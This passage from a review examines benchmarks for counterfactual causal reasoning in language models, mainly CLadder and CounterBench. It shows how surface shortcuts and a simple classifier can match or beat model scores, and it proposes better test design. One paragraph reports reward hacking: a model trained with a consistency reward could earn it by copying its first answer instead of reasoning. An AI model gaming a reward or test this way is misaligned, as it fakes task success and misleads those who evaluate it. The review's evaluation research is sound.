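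The team tested six open models, the largest of which was Phi-4. On GSM8K, most models' accuracy was higher than their consistency, which the team takes as a sign that those models had memorised some of the answers. On CruxEval, a set of questions about short Python functions, consistency was generally higher. This could mean that the models handled changes well or that they repeated their own mistakes.

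The check can be used to filter answers. If the first and third answers differ, the model starts again, and it needed 3.97 attempts on average to reach agreement. Filtering improved accuracy on altered versions of GSM8K and CruxEval over both asking once and adding two worked examples to the prompt. Neither of those methods let the model try repeatedly, so the gain may come partly from discarding low-confidence answers. Comparing the filter with asking the plain question until two answers agree would show how much the changed fact contributes.

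Lin and colleagues also used the check as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model can earn this reward by making the first and third answers match, whether or not it reasons about the change. The team had to stop training early to limit this. Putting the three steps in separate replies would make copying the first answer harder, but it takes more computation.

A version of the check with hidden conditions could catch resampling. Suppose that, on the day when the pump ran and the floor was wet, somebody had disabled the pump and restored it before this made any difference. The floor must still be wet, because nothing that affects it has changed. A model that draws new hidden conditions, with the pump running, would get a wet floor with a probability of only 5/8. But the prompt already states that the floor was wet, so a model could also pass by repeating that.

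## Whether a high score shows causal reasoning

A language model can answer a counterfactual question correctly without inferring the hidden conditions, changing one variable and recalculating. Miller and colleagues' networks could have reached nearly perfect answers with a single formula, without working out the noise. A model that has seen many questions of one kind may also have learned a shortcut that happens to match the answer key. Treating a high score as evidence of the three steps therefore assumes that no simpler method would score as well. Whether this holds depends on the questions, and researchers have examined it most closely for CLadder.

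### What CLadder contains

CLadder's generator chooses a story, a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question, then writes them out as a paragraph that ends in a yes-or-no question. The types cover all three of Pearl's levels, and four of them are counterfactual:

- Effect of treatment on the treated: would the people who took a drug have done better or worse without it?
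- Natural direct effect: how does a treatment change the outcome other than through an intermediate variable?
- Natural indirect effect: how does the outcome change if only the intermediate variable responds to the treatment?
- Deterministic counterfactual: given fixed rules with no probabilities, what would have followed if one event had been different?

Questions about direct and indirect effects need no abduction, because they concern averages over everyone and include no evidence about a particular case. Deterministic questions, such as the one about the dark room in Lu and colleagues' tests, often need none either. Of the four types, only the effect of treatment on the treated regularly requires the answerer to update on a fact that the intervention changes, in this case that these people took the drug.

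*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 scored 62 per cent on CLadder and LLaMa-1 scored 44. Jin and colleagues concluded then that language models might still be far from reliable at causal reasoning. Scores have since risen steeply. On 9,866 new questions that Clarke and colleagues generated with CLadder's public code, GPT-5.2 scored 91.7 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5 and GPT-5.5 94.7, when allowed to reason before answering. Other researchers have used CLadder data in more than 20 evaluations, and some treat such scores as evidence that language models can do causal inference.

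### Comparing the first two numbers

Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severe cases, so that 80 per cent of treated patients are severe, compared with half of all patients. Among mild cases, 60 per cent recover without the drug and 70 per cent with it. Among severe cases, 20 per cent recover without it and 40 per cent with it. Would the treated patients have been less likely to recover without the drug?

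Three methods lead to the answer yes, but only one is correct. The correct method weights the two groups as they occur among treated patients, of whom 46 per cent recover and 28 per cent would have recovered without the drug. Someone who ignores that these patients were treated weights the groups equally and compares 55 per cent with 40. Someone who reads only the first two numbers sees that 70 is more than 60.

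Clarke and colleagues found that the last method nearly always works in CLadder, both for this type of question and for questions about the average effect of a treatment on everyone. The answerer compares the first two probabilities and checks whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, which works even when the question lists as many as seven probabilities. A correct answer therefore doesn't show counterfactual reasoning, because the method uses neither the graph nor the evidence. The fact that these patients took the drug changes how likely each was to be a severe case, and the method skips that inference.

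Yu and Zhou print two CLadder questions about average effects, and the shortcut gives the right answer to only the first. In that question, doctors assign a drug treatment to some patients. Assignment raises the share who take all their drugs from 18 to 59 per cent, while the share with freckles falls from 30 to 29 per cent. If assignment affects freckles only through taking the drugs, then taking them makes freckles slightly less likely, and the answer to "will it increase the chance?" is no. Comparing 30 with 29 gives the same answer. In the second question, assignment lowers the share of patients who have a sister from 48 to 8 per cent and raises the share with low cholesterol from 71 to 76 per cent. Under the same assumption, having a sister makes low cholesterol less likely, so the answer is again no, but comparing 71 with 76 gives yes.

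To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them is larger, and whether words such as "increase" appear. The table gives its accuracy and GPT-5.5's, in per cent.

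| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

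The forest scored higher than every language model in the study on questions about the effect of treatment on the treated. It also answered every question about collider bias correctly, because CLadder sets those answers from the wording without using the numbers. But it did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals.

The questions that most need abduction have the easiest shortcut, and the ones the forest does badly on mostly require following rules forward. A high score on either kind therefore cannot show that a model infers hidden conditions. But GPT-5.5 must have some method the forest lacks, because it scored 94.0 per cent on the deterministic questions. Reasoning first also raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3 to 91.7 per cent. Comparing two numbers needs no step-by-step reasoning, so much of that gain probably comes from calculation.

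### Removing what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues argue that language models have learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data in many public repositories. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can check this, but the patterns are easy to learn. Four open models scored between 52 and 64 per cent before training on labelled questions, above 80 per cent after 2,000 questions, and above 94 per cent after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion.

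The team also removed the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They take this as a sign that the models were not doing formal causal inference, which depends on the graph. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some questions can be answered without the graph. Questions about simple probabilities and correlations, about a quarter of the set, belong to Pearl's first level and don't need one. Deterministic questions state their rules separately from the graph, so they can be solved without it. In other questions, the choice of probabilities in the prompt hints at which variables matter.

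They next removed the first probability, then the second, then all of them. Accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50 per cent they expected from guessing. However, a sensible guesser can also beat 50 per cent. If a generator draws two probabilities evenly and independently between 0 and 1, someone who sees only one of them can guess which is larger correctly three times in four. For example, a model given 90 per cent would be reasoning well if it guessed that the missing number was lower.

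Deleting single words gave stranger results. The team ran GPT-5.2 a hundred times on each version of some questions about simple probabilities. It always answered one question correctly, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8 per cent of the time, and removing any one of several words raised this to nearly 100. These changes would not affect a method that depended only on the numbers and the graph. These were first-level questions, though, so the results don't show how sensitive the counterfactual answers are to wording.

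### The CounterBench rerun

A general skill should carry over to similar questions in another test. Clarke and colleagues gave the same models CounterBench, which uses chains of invented events, and asked for one-word answers. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 49.3. With reasoning, they scored 50.3 and 52.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, several generations older, scored 48.6, and a random forest scored 79.1.

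Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on CounterBench and reported a score of 83.57 per cent. The other five models they tested, all from 2025 or 2026, scored between 76.74 and 85.71. A gap of more than 30 points between scores for the same model on the same benchmark must come largely from how the researchers ran the test.

Prompts can make that much difference. In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent with a plain prompt and 89.4 per cent with CoIn, whose prompt also gives worked examples. A model that must answer in one word and does not reason first has no room to trace up to nine events. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the reasoning versions did no better. They could probably follow rules, given GPT-5.5's score on CLadder's deterministic questions.

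CounterBench's wording may have misled the models. Its stories contain phrases like "X and V1 together cause V2", which normally means that V2 needs both but could also mean that each contributes. In the printed backdoor example, the answer is no on the first reading and yes on the second. A worked example in the CoIn prompt is even harder to interpret. In it, an event called pexu causes kraz, pexu without kraz causes hwax, and "we observed" hwax. If kraz always follows pexu, hwax can never occur, so the prompt's answer makes sense only if the observation comes from the imagined world in which somebody has removed kraz.

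Two doctoral students specialising in causal inference matched the answer key on 97.75 per cent of 200 questions, so people can learn the conventions. But they first worked through practice examples and agreed on how to read the questions, while models given a one-word prompt get no such help. Still, confusing phrases alone would not push every model to almost exactly 50 per cent. Such similar scores from models of such different ability suggest that many of them gave the same answer to nearly every question, as GPT-4o mini did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

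The forest's score is easier to understand. In a story made only of plain links, removing the first event stops everything after it, so the answer is always no. The answer can be yes only if some event has another possible cause or occurs because something else is absent. Words such as "or" therefore help predict the answer, and "or" is one of the forest's features. Clarke and colleagues describe this success as transfer from CLadder, which is puzzling because the forest failed on the CLadder questions most like CounterBench's.

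Their study makes the important point that a high score on CLadder is not enough to show causal reasoning, because the forest, which cannot reason about causes, scores 87 per cent. The study does not show that GPT-5.5 and its successors score well by using the same patterns as the forest. The models' strengths differ from the forest's, and the CounterBench result, which the team presents as a failure to generalise, conflicts with the much higher figure that Wang and colleagues report for the same model.

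### Familiar words

Yu and Zhou studied a different shortcut, in which a model relies on remembered causal facts instead of the numbers in the question. They replaced the variable names in 1,500 CLadder questions with placeholders, so "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, but kept the numbers. Five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters answered both versions without reasoning first.

Average accuracy on interventional questions fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent. On counterfactual questions it fell from 56.0 to 53.4 per cent, which removed nearly half of the models' lead over guessing. Accuracy on observational questions did not drop. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average on interventional questions. The small models lost the most, 21.3 points, on stories with a well-known causal link, such as those about vaccines, while their accuracy rose slightly on some neutral stories.

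The replacement itself causes some of the drop in accuracy. In one printed question, the facts describe people "who drink coffee", but the question asks whether "X2 coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring. In another, freckles are X3 in the facts, but the question asks about X2. Because of these mismatches, even a perfect reasoner could get both questions wrong. Yu and Zhou accept that some questions become ungrammatical but doubt that this matters much, partly because the same replacement had almost no effect on CLadder's nonsense-word questions. But the models were already near chance on those questions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

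Other results on nonsense-word questions suggest that models do not rely on familiar words. Jin and colleagues included these questions from the start and found essentially no change in performance. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1 per cent on them, 94.2 on the "easy" set and 95.2 on stories that contradict common sense. *Caliper*'s results therefore describe models that answer without reasoning first, and current reasoning models do not seem to need the familiar words. However, nonsense words do not rule out the number shortcut, because they leave the probabilities and their order unchanged.

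The same limitation explains an apparent conflict between two studies of surface patterns. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks. On nine of them, the classifiers' answers matched the correct ones clearly more often than chance. According to Clarke and colleagues, that study placed CLadder among the least exploitable benchmarks. A classifier that counts words treats "30%" and "29%" as unrelated words, so it cannot tell which is larger, whereas the random forest has a feature for that comparison. A benchmark can therefore resist the word-based classifiers and still be exploitable by the random forest.

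Changing the question's form also lowers scores. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to CLadder questions that overrides something stated earlier. The best models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families scored about 20 points lower on the altered questions. Extra reasoning steps probably don't explain the drop, because models did worse on altered school mathematics problems with three steps than on original ones with seven. These alterations test the action step but not abduction.

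### Safeguards for questions that need abduction

CLadder's weaknesses suggest that a test of abduction should randomise the direction of each effect, the rule that combines two causes, and the order of the facts, as well as the numbers. In CLadder's easy version, each familiar story has causal effects in a fixed direction, and the hard version reverses them, so a model can often answer by recognising the story. Clarke and colleagues doubt that any public generator can avoid learnable patterns and suggest keeping both the generator and its data private. That would protect the test, but outsiders could not check the answer key.

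Another test is to delete the evidence and ask the question again. Vashishtha and colleagues removed the need for abduction by revealing the hidden value, whereas deleting the evidence leaves the model nothing to infer that value from. Without the facts that the pump ran and the floor was wet, the probability of a wet floor with the pump disabled falls from 4/7 to 1/4. A model that answers 4/7 both times is not using the evidence. Comparing the two answers is more informative than checking whether accuracy falls to 50 per cent, because both versions of the question have a known answer.

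Test makers should also train a simple classifier on their own questions and publish its score for each question type. The classifier needs features that compare numbers as well as features that count words. Pacchiardi and colleagues also compare each language model's accuracy on the questions the classifier gets right and on those the classifier gets wrong. A model that relies on the same pattern as the classifier should do much worse on the second group. But for CLadder's questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, the random forest gets only about 12 in 1,200 wrong. That is too few for a useful comparison, so the generator would have to produce more questions on which the shortcut fails.

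Questions whose counterfactual and interventional answers differ are one source of evidence about causal reasoning. Suppose a drug lowers recovery from 70 to 60 per cent in mild cases and raises it from 20 to 40 per cent in severe ones. Half of all patients are severe cases, but 80 per cent of those who took the drug were mild. Giving it to everyone would raise recovery from 45 to 50 per cent. But 56 per cent of the patients who took it recovered, and 60 per cent of them would have recovered without it. Ignoring the evidence that these patients were treated therefore makes the drug appear to have helped them when it lowered their recovery rate. Simply comparing the first two recovery rates in the question gives the right answer if the mild cases are listed first and the wrong one if the severe cases are, so the order has to vary.

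Pairs of questions are a stricter test. In one example, the pump ran and the floor was wet, and the model must say whether the floor would probably have been wet with the pump disabled. In the first version, somebody saw a leak, so the probability is 2/5 and the answer is no. In the second, somebody checked and found no leak, so the answer is yes. The model earns credit only if it gets both right. Resampling the noise gives "no" both times. Counting the contexts without weighting them gives "yes" both times, and so does leaving the leak in place after disabling the pump. All three faulty procedures fail the pair, and random guessing passes it one time in four.

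A classifier could still learn to associate "leak" with the answer "no". Randomizing the probabilities prevents this. For example, if storms came on half of all days instead of a quarter, the probability after a leak would be 2/3 and the answer would be "yes".
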